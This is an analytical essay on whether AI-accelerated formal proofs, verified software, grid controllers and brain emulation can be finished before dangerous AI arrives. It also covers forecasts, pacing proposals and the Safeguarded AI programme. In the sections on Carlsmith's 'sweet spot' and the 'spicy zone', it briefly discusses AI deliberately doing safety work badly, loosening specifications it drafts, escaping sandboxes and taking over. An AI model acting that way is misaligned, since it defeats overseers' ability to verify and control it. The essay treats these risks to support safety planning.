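If all three premises are true of a program, AI's help comes too late for it. The third premise is needed because a program that needs only three more months could still finish during a tense half-year. A program is in time if it finishes before the dangerous date, d. That can happen if little work is left, the speedup arrives well before d, or someone pushes d back.

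### One ability with two uses

For software, there is strong evidence that helpful AI is also dangerous AI. To prove that a program never crashes, a prover must rule out every way it could crash, and any way it cannot rule out may be an opening for an attacker. Claude found hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries while writing proofs about them.

Cryptography gives an even clearer example. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. According to *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The same model therefore strengthened the case for some systems while weakening it for others, and Lean checked both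 kinds of proof. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the current US standards.

Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

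This matters for provable safety because many proofs depend on cryptography. Some proofs about Signal assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. If AI finds an easy way to solve one of them, the proof is still valid, but an attacker can read the messages. Since the companies named no algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether any published proof relies on a weakened assumption. Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesizers that accept only digitally signed sequences depends on the same kind of assumption.

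The announcement also suggests that the companies found the weaknesses faster than everyone else will replace the affected software. But a developer that finds a weakness and tells the government first has not done any harm with it. Harm would require the model, or someone with access to it, to use the weakness before the software is replaced.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

The other route to dangerous capability is AI that automates AI research. The most direct measurement is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

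Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the progress on algorithms takes nine times the labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a speedup of around ten for Anthropic's researchers, with wide uncertainty. The company's staff informally report about twelve.

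If the estimate is right, a tenfold gain in labor speeds up AI progress only about twofold, because computing power also limits progress. Computing power doesn't limit proof projects to the same degree, so the same AI could speed them up more and help them stay ahead of AI companies. But they have other limits, such as people's time to review specifications.

The most aggressive forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, try to date the arrival of AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They all expect it to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main methods give these dates:

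| What they extrapolate | Date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods all rely heavily on data from one company. The February date is also the median forecast of a model that had just failed badly. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup as large as the one METR's figures implied three months later. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

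The group's earlier forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

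Other people who follow the subject closely were less surprised by METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the labs had been saying roughly this for some time, and that an earlier Anthropic document had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

There is also evidence against a general speedup. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement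 a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the situation may have changed within those few weeks, or the index may not capture what Kavukcuoglu had in mind.

The calculations below use mid-2027 to mid-2029 as the period when AI becomes dangerous. This range is a guess that covers most of the published extrapolations and leaves some room for the forecasters to be too early again, but it could easily be wrong in either direction.

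### Help that nobody has to trust

The strongest reply to the too-late argument is that AI can be useful for safety before it is good enough, or trustworthy enough, to be left in charge. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this period the "sweet spot". AI can then greatly improve people's ability to handle AI risk, but it cannot take over, given the precautions in place, which might include a sandbox it can't escape.

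Carlsmith does not claim that such a period must exist or last long. AI may become able to help only when it is already able to take over. Or it may improve so fast that the sweet spot lasts a few weeks. Even if it lasts longer, people may fail to get useful work out of the AI. Carlsmith regards three reasons for this failure as the most fundamental:

- People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad.
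- An AI system that wants power may deliberately do safety work badly.
- An AI system able to do the work may also be able to take over, so people would have to make it safe before using it.

Proofs avoid most of the first two problems, because Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof whether the AI made a mistake or meant to deceive. A hostile AI could still refuse to find a proof, but people would notice that the proof was missing.

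This protection doesn't cover the specification itself, which an AI could loosen while drafting it. Ammann's programme assumes that AI can greatly speed up formal methods without being trusted blindly, but Ammann adds that the size of the gain depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. The programme is watching whether developers can still steer leading models through 2030.

Brain emulation is a harder case because no small, trusted program can check a proposed rule for how synapses change. People would have to test the AI's work with more experiments or trust it without checking.

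The third problem remains even for proofs, since an AI system might try to break out of its sandbox while writing one. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, though it found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the end of September, Claude agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. So at least for proofs, 2026 was probably part of the period when AI is capable enough to help but not yet too dangerous to use.

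AI's particular strengths also help here. Much of METR's evidence is about tasks with clear answers, and proving a stated theorem is one such task. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to pursue. An AI that was excellent at proofs but mediocre at long-term strategy would be very useful and not especially dangerous.

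This weakens the first two premises, because they treat ability as a single level that AI either has or has not reached. Carlsmith's model makes the same simplification. One reader objected that safety depends on much besides ability and that the model's categories reflect how people argue about AI more than how AI works. Carlsmith defended the simplification as a tradeoff. It still limits what the idea of a sweet spot can show, since there may be one for proofs but not for emulation.

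Some researchers reject the whole approach. According to Carlsmith, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, think people must make radical progress on alignment (making AI want what people intend) before they can use AI labor safely. They also think people at their present level of ability cannot make that progress. An early 2024 statement of their view named uploading, another word for emulation, as one way to produce smarter people who could. Uploading would take a long time, so the plan needs a sustained global pause in AI development. People who find this convincing should care much more about emulation than about provers, and much more about a pause than about either.

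### Changing the order in which abilities arrive

Carlsmith also worries that AI may learn to do AI research long before it learns to do safety research. That seems plausible when the safety research is writing specifications, because an AI company can measure in hours whether a change makes a model better, while a bad specification may go unnoticed for years.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that people can bring some protective uses of AI forward, and that small gains may be enough to get them ahead of a threat. Suppose AI that can break into a type of control system is due in month 10, and AI that can verify the system is due in month 13. If better training data and tools bring the verifier forward by four months, it arrives a month before the AI that can break in. Four months would matter much less if the two were due ten years apart.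 They also matter more when AI is improving quickly, because models then get much stronger each month.

Forethought gives several ways to get this help sooner. People can collect examples of good work for AI to learn from, write tests that score the AI automatically, build software around existing models, persuade companies to set aside computing power, and prepare users to adopt the result. One advantage over slowing down dangerous uses is that a single team can act without anyone else's agreement, for example by building a set of specifications with known flaws for AI to practise on.

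Forethought guesses that this might save only weeks or months for profitable or fashionable applications, since companies are already working on them, but many months or even years for neglected ones. Finding software bugs and writing code pay well, but almost nobody is paid to agree on what a grid controller must never do, so that work may have more room to speed up. In the *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought advises aiming for gains in the near future, because it is easier to predict and the technology is less likely to change in the meantime.

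This approach has limits for both programs. Better provers are also better at finding bugs, so work on provers speeds up both attackers and defenders. It helps defenders more only if they can fix their software at least as fast as attackers can exploit the bugs. Better data can help AI predict how neurons behave, but it cannot make cultured neurons mature sooner.

### Finish dates for four goals

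A range for d makes the calculation possible for particular goals. Each goal requires some work that AI speeds up and some that it mostly does not. The finish dates below assume that the work AI speeds up comes first.

Verified critical software here means a checked sandbox, operating-system kernel and encrypted connections in use at one leading AI company. The controller manages the batteries on a power grid. The frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models, and the goal is to prove that it never gives working instructions for some specific weapon, whatever the prompt. The last goal is an emulation of a particular person.

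| Goal | Work AI speeds up, in years at the old pace | Speedup | Other work | Finish, if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified critical software | 10 (guess) | 10 to 40 times | 6 months to 2 years (guess) | October 2027 to January 2030 |
| Verified grid controller | 5 (guess) | 10 to 40 times | 2 to 5 years (guess) | February 2029 to July 2032 |
| Proof about a frontier model | 30 to 100 (wild guess) | 2 to 10 times (guess) | At least a year (guess) | 2031 at the earliest, perhaps never |
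| Human emulation | Nearly all the thinking | Close to instant, once AI is better at it than people | 1 to 2 years from then | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |

The speedups of 10 to 40 times for software and controllers come from estimates of the labor saved on the 2026 proofs. Those estimates were rough, and labor savings are often larger than time savings, so the early dates are optimistic.

**Critical software** has a real chance of finishing before mid-2029, but not much chance before mid-2027. The proofs take three months in the best case and a year in the worst. The other work, which includes modelling processors that run many threads at once, reviewing the specifications and installing the result, takes from six months to two years. In both the best and worst cases, halving the other work would save as much time as making the proofs instant.

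Partial verification is also useful. A company that has verified only its sandbox has closed one escape route for a misbehaving AI, and each further component it verifies closes another. This is the main reason to think the argument that help will come too late fails for software.

**The grid controller** will probably miss the window. Even if the proofs took no time, it would finish at most six months sooner, because most of the time goes to the specification, the model of the grid, at least a winter of trials and a regulator's approval. AI may help with the modelling, which would make the lower end of the range more realistic. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which is attempting something similar, ends in late 2027. Ammann writes that AI has progressed faster than the programme's founders expected. The programme has responded by moving £18 million from training AI models to building tools,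 and by starting with cybersecurity.

**A proof about a frontier model** is a different kind of problem, because nobody knows how to produce one. The 30 to 100 years in the table are a placeholder for research that may need several new ideas. The earliest date assumes 30 years of research, a tenfold speedup and one year to write the specification, which gives 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4 years. There is no latest date, because the property may be false. Users keep finding ways around the safety precautions of language models, and nobody can prove that a precaution always works if it sometimes fails. If companies keep releasing new models every few months, the proof would also be out of date by the time it was finished, unless provers could redo it for each model.

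**A human emulation** always arrives one to two years after AI becomes dangerous on the route the table assumes. The table's dates start when AI can do nearly all the thinking, and AI that can do that can also automate AI research. This route also needs someone to spend about $10 billion at exactly the time AI becomes that capable. The slower route, with AI as a helpful tool, leads to Schons's date of the late 2040s. Unlike partly verified software, a partly finished emulation gives almost no protection, because a scan without learning rules can't think.

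So the too-late argument is right about human emulation, probably right about the other two hard goals, and mostly wrong about software. Its third premise matters most for the grid controller. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028 and people stay in control of it for a few years, the controller could still be finished in time to help. Carlsmith calls that situation the "spicy zone", in which AI could take over and people are relying on it to choose not to, so few people would want to plan around it.

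### What a slowdown would change

All these dates assume that AI companies keep going as fast as they can. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slower pace so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

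The wait would delay AI progress by less than its full length, because researchers would keep working with the older model in the meantime. If the old model lets research go at pace a and the new one would let it go at pace b, a wait of D days delays the next model by:

delay = D × (1 − a/b)

Suppose each new model makes research one and a half times as fast. A 90-day wait before using it then sets the company back 30 days, or 60 days if each new model triples the pace. If three such models come before dangerous capability, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay that capability by two to six months in total.

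Two to six months is a short time for most of these goals. It gives the grid controller part of a winter, and an emulation project time to grow one or two batches of neurons if they mature quickly. It is worth more for software, where working at 10 to 40 times the old pace for that long amounts to about two to twenty years of ordinary proof work.

A wait could also give defenders a head start with the new model, an advantage the delay formula leaves out. The rule restricts using the model to build its successor, so people could presumably use it for other work immediately. Each wait would then give defenders two or three months with the best model while AI researchers did without it. Google DeepMind needed four weeks for its Signal proofs, so a 90-day wait is long enough for three such projects in a row, or many more in parallel. Legislators could explicitly provide for this use of the wait.

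Anthropic's own commitment is much weaker. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one, which by the same formula delays it by five to nine days per model. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That delay may matter more than the waits, because the new model can't do any work until it has been trained.

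The proposal has critics on both sides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but says that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

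A pause would change the table far more than a wait would. If companies stopped improving AI for five years from January 2027 but kept using the models they had, the earliest date for dangerous AI would move from mid-2027 to mid-2032.

- Critical software would be finished with more than two years to spare, even in the worst case.
- The grid controller would be finished in time, or within weeks of it.
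- For the frontier model, one year on the specification would leave four years of research. At 2 to 10 times the old pace, that is 8 to 40 years' worth, which would be enough only if the lowest guesses are right. The model would at least stop changing, so a proof would not go out of date.
- A human emulation would hardly benefit, because the AI that could finish it in a year or two is the AI that the pause would prevent. Five years might be enough for a fly.

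Emulation therefore needs either a pause of decades or a much bigger budget. The institute's leaders had accepted that a long pause was necessary. Anyone who proposes a short pause followed by a human emulation has to explain how the work would get done in time.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Suppose a program has 20 years of work left at its old pace, and today's models let it run twice as fast, while next year's would let it run five times as fast. During a three-year pause starting today, the program would complete six years of that work. If the pause started a year from now, the program would complete 15. For this reason, Carlsmith argues that if people have only a limited amount of restraint, they should save it for the sweet spot.

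Pausing later is risky, though, because next year's models may already be too dangerous, and the people who promised to stop may not do so. Carlsmith admits that plans to race ahead and stop at the last second "justifiably invite skepticism". Early restraint could also make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have practised it. Given forecasts of 2027, waiting another year for better help looks hard to justify for any program limited mainly by people rather than provers.

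Whether a long pause is possible is mostly a political question. Lifland quotes Amodei as calling a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that the US lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, so any slowdown long enough to matter requires an agreement with China. Each side would then have to check that the other is complying. Carlsmith mentions monitoring devices on AI chips that AI could help design, and both sides would want proof that such a device does only what the agreement allows. The device's software could be among the first verified components, though, as with Omohundro's DNA synthesizers, someone would still have to make the hardware tamper-resistant.

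## What to work on now and what to leave to later AI

If AI will soon do a year of today's work in a week, a program gains little by doing that work now. Other work will take almost as long even with better AI, and a program that postpones it may run out of time. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme had to sort its work this way halfway through a four-year plan. It is the best-documented case of a safety program that changed its plans because AI improved faster than expected.

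### The plan of 2024

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) illustrated what success could be worth with the example of Britain's power grid, which cost £7 billion to balance in 2022/3.

The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI controller operate only if there was a proof that its chance of causing harm was below an agreed limit. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to build the gatekeeper by adapting frontier models. One model would help engineers write the world model and the specification, and another would search for the proof. A training process would adjust the controller until that model found one. A single British institution with strong security was to do the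 machine-learning work, because the results could also make AI easier to misuse. Other teams would build the tools, such as a language for writing models and a proof checker, and test the system in industry.

Dalrymple's larger hope was that rival powers would agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers until the danger had passed. In Dalrymple's simplified model, cooperation becomes rational if the safe route takes less than about 15 years and yields more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that people in 2024 expected 30 years and 3 percent, which gave nobody a reason to cooperate. A successful programme was supposed to change those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent.

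### What AI progress did to the plan

In June 2025 the programme invited teams to compete for its machine-learning work, an £18 million award listed in DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It had already offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. It stopped the selection five months after the call opened.

Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. Dalrymple thought the programme would probably choose no team, because many of the abilities it wanted to pay for would "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

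The £18 million went to the tools instead. Dalrymple wanted them to work with whatever models the AI companies built, and to cover software and hardware as well as physical systems like power grids. The companies might also use the tools to train their models, since they are eager for new and difficult tasks, and it is much harder for a model to get a wrong answer past a trusted kernel than past a set of test cases.

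The programme's bet that AI companies would develop the ability to write proofs turned out to be right within a year, as the Fermat and Signal projects showed. But the cancelled team was also supposed to train models that help scientists write world models, and to train controllers that are easy to verify. There is much less evidence that AI companies are developing these abilities on their own, since the big results of 2026 were proofs about mathematics and code. The companies compete to prove famous theorems but have less commercial reason to make a grid controller verifiable, so the programme may have cancelled two jobs that they have not taken up.

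The same progress undermined the political half of the plan. The programme, where Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through gatekeepers at much lower risk than through a general chatbot. That made sense as long as companies might keep the riskiest models off the open market, a hypothesis the programme now considers false. Governments are also hard to persuade to take a safe route that needs 10 to 13 years if dangerous AI may be two years away, which may be why Ammann had become less hopeful about timely agreement by May 2026. The programme dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

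AI progress produced the provers that the programme had planned to fund, but it also used up the time the programme needed for an international agreement.

### Planning eight weeks at a time

The new plan assumes that AI will keep improving unpredictably. In May 2026 Ammann's programme offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" that build and verify security software, and a "red team" that attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies its software for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and picking a new target, which can be more ambitious if AI has improved.

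The budgets show how far the programme expects computers to replace labor. Each blue team, typically two to four people, gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and may spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so computing could take up to £1.6 million, roughly half the budget.

Cybersecurity suits a short schedule because software can be updated quickly and a red team can test the result in a week. But the programme estimates that attacks on code alone account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involves methods such as tricking employees or compromising a supplier, which a proof about software does not prevent. By its own account, the programme also needs the operators of critical infrastructure to help get the specifications right, and better AI does not give them more time to do so. Ammann's programme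 is still accepting applications and has yet to announce the winners of the first round.

### The case against early money for emulation

Dalrymple has also proposed a crash program for brain emulation. Sandberg and others debate it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, including whether neuron barcoding is the main obstacle. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues instead that money spent on emulation before AI is very capable saves almost no time.

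Its author expects later AI to redo most of the field's thinking, and do it better. The field is also too small to absorb a lot of money quickly, because hiring people and building laboratories takes years. If very capable AI arrives within five years, the author expects a billion dollars to have basically no useful impact. Early data may also be the wrong data. A mouse connectome would help a later project only if it recorded the right molecules, and nobody can tell which molecules those are without knowing the learning rules.

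The memo puts rough numbers on this:

| Very capable AI arrives in | Field's spending until then | Time all that work saves later | Time saved by a $100 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The last column hardly changes because a longer wait gives the field more time to produce something useful but also makes the grant a smaller part of the total. All the savings are guesses.

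### What a few days are worth if a pause may collapse

Emulations add little if much better AI is already in use when they arrive. The memo therefore assumes that they matter only if governments have paused AI development, and that funding them early matters only if the pause might collapse just before they are ready.

Suppose the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month. The probability that it lasts t months is e^(−ht). If the emulations take T months to build and early work makes them ready D months sooner, the chance of finishing in time rises by:

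e^(−h(T − D)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hD × e^(−hT)

This gain is largest when h = 1/T, meaning that the pause lasts on average as long as the build takes. The gain is then D/(eT). For a 12-month build and a saving of 0.3 months, that is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent.

The gain is smaller for any other average pause length. If pauses average three months, almost none will outlast a 12-month build, and the gain is about 0.2 percent. If they average ten years, nearly all will, and the gain is again about 0.2 percent. The memo uses 0.3 percent as a reasonable figure.

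It then multiplies this by a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10 percent chance that a pause is politically possible, and a guess that emulations would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. By this estimate, $100 million lowers the risk by about three in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 24,000 lives in expectation, at about $4,000 each. So when the memo calls the spending "probably not cost-effective", it is comparing it with other spending on existential risk, and even by that standard it says a $10 million grant might be worth making.

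The formula is correct, but its inputs are open to challenge.

- **The time saved.** If early work replaced one three-month batch of cultured neurons, D would be 3 instead of 0.3 and the gain would be about 10 percent. The memo's author doubts that this is possible, because almost nobody is working on the learning rules and progress may need the very AI that would make the work obsolete.
- **The steady risk of collapse.** A treaty is more likely to have an expiry date. Suppose a pause ends after exactly 12 months and the build is equally likely to take any time between 6 and 21 months. Being 0.3 months earlier then raises the chance of success by two percentage points, more than double the supposed maximum.
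- **When the pause starts.** The memo assumes that AI good enough to do the research already exists and is available during the pause. If governments stop earlier, people have to do most of the work themselves, and later AI doesn't supersede it. If early funding saved two years on a 20-year build, the gain could be about 4 percent.
- **The two 10 percent guesses.** Someone who thinks that both chances are 30 percent gets nine times the value.

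The case for early funding is therefore strongest for people who expect a long pause to start soon, which the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want. Without such a pause, the memo is probably right about large grants, because the other probabilities would still be small even if D were wrong by a factor of ten.

Early work could also do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a half-finished emulation program would mostly help AI developers, because it is much easier to use some of the brain's methods than to copy a whole brain. One commenter on the post agrees about emulation research in general but is enthusiastic about certain brain-mapping projects. The worry looks minor for a $100 million grant, which the memo estimates would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

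### A rule for ordering the work

The programme's change of plan and the memo depend on different parts of the same calculation. Suppose a job takes w months now, and later AI will do it s times faster. Doing it early saves the later schedule w/s months, provided that the later project would otherwise have to wait for it. Early work may also turn out to be useless, so the saving should be multiplied by r, the chance that the result is still wanted:

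expected time saved = r × w ÷ s

Safeguarded AI cancelled its machine-learning team because s had become very large. The memo's author is pessimistic about emulation mainly because r is small.

The table applies the formula to both programs. The speedups of 40 and 84 come from estimates for the 2026 software proofs and for the tracing system PATHFINDER. The other inputs are guesses.

| Job done now | Months now (w) | Later speedup (s) | Chance still useful (r) | Months saved |
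|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs for one version of a program | 12 | 40 | 50% | 0.15 |
| Tracing neurons with pre-PATHFINDER methods | 12 | 84 | 50% | 0.07 |
| Agreeing on a grid specification with its operator | 12 | 2 | 70% | 4.2 |
| Recording a grid through a winter to test a model of it | 6 | 1 | 80% | 4.8 |
| One batch of cultured neurons | 3 | 1 | 10% | 0.3 |

The formula leaves out any benefit a job brings before the later project starts. Proofs about software in use today score badly in the table but are still worth doing now, because they can protect people within months. The rule applies to work whose benefits come later, and it favors agreed specifications, physical data that will stay relevant, and institutions that can judge a proof.

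By this rule, Safeguarded AI was right to stop paying for provers. Its decision about physical systems is harder to judge. A grid controller was unlikely to be finished before the programme ends in 2027, or even before AI becomes dangerous, so dropping the demonstration was reasonable. But such a demonstration depends on slow work that would also hold up later AI. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains about their needs and modelled how the chains operate. Those interviews will still be useful when provers are ten times better. The programme is letting such projects run to their scheduled end and may extend a few. Continuing to fund several of them on small budgets, without promising a working controller, would probably be good value.

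For emulation, the rule favors data that stays useful whatever the learning rules turn out to be. The paired recordings and brain maps that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend are a good candidate, because later AI can check its theories against them. Another good candidate for work now is a tested design for a fast microscope with fine enough resolution. Later AI could improve the design quickly, but factories would still need time to build thousands of microscopes. Laboratories might also grow neurons, fix them at chosen moments and store them, so that later AI could decide which molecules to look for. That would raise r only if the stored cells keep the molecules that matter.

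Governments would also have to decide whether a volunteer may consent to a destructive scan and what rights the copy would have. These debates could take years, and better AI will not make people agree much sooner. They also cost very little to start.

### Tools and questions for later provers

A tool speeds up every job that uses it. If a job would take later AI six months, a tool that doubles its speed saves three months, and it saves time again on the next job. This is why the £18 million may do more good spent on tools than it would have done on one team's models. The risk is that AI companies will build better tools for themselves, or that later AI will write such tools in an afternoon.

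Shared foundations are a safer investment, because people and AI systems have to agree on them. The obvious example is Lean, which most of the big proofs of 2026 use. Yet *Asking the Right Question* (2026) reported in April that the nonprofit coordinating its development was "fighting to stay funded". Someone will have to maintain the language and its library whichever company has the best prover. Similarly, Ammann has not yet settled who will maintain the programme's own tools when the funding ends.

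People can also prepare questions for later AI. *Theoretical alignment's second chance*, a December 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a period in which AI would be superb at proving theorems but still poor at long-term planning. The speed of theoretical safety research would then depend on people's skill at posing questions. The post recommended that researchers agree on formal definitions of the quantities they care about, without waiting for proofs, and that each of them write a list of 100 to 1,000 questions. Otherwise they would waste the first week or two after the release of a powerful prover thinking of what to ask.

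The post gave researchers two to three months to prepare, which was much too short. Claude's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem 21 months later. But the period the post predicted looks a lot like 2026, and a list finished a year early would have lost little of its value. If the list had been late, two idle weeks for provers working at 10 to 40 times the old pace would have wasted as much proof work as people used to do in 20 to 80 weeks.

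A good entry is more precise than "Is this sandbox safe?" It might read: "Whatever program runs in the sandbox, at most ten bits an hour reach the outside network except through the logged channel." The entry should include examples of sandboxes that ought to pass and ought to fail, to catch a statement that is too loose. It should also explain how the engineers will use the answer. A proof would let them rely on the sandbox, and a program that exceeds the limit would show them what to fix.

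AI can now draft such entries too, so a list of purely mathematical conjectures may soon be out of date. The ten-bit limit will last longer because it reflects people's decision about how much leakage to accept.

Many important questions are not ready for a list like this. In the comments on *A list of things I might do with a proof oracle*, its author guessed that only two or three of the ideas would be practical before AI becomes vastly superhuman. Another commenter objected that some of them could not be formalized without a strongly superhuman AI. Better provers would not resolve this objection, because it is about stating the questions.

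The research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has examples of this difficulty. One is the question of which large-scale measurements distinguish different outcomes of training, such as a model that memorizes and a model that generalizes. No prover can start on this until somebody has proposed and defined the measurements. For questions like this, the definitions are the part to work on now.
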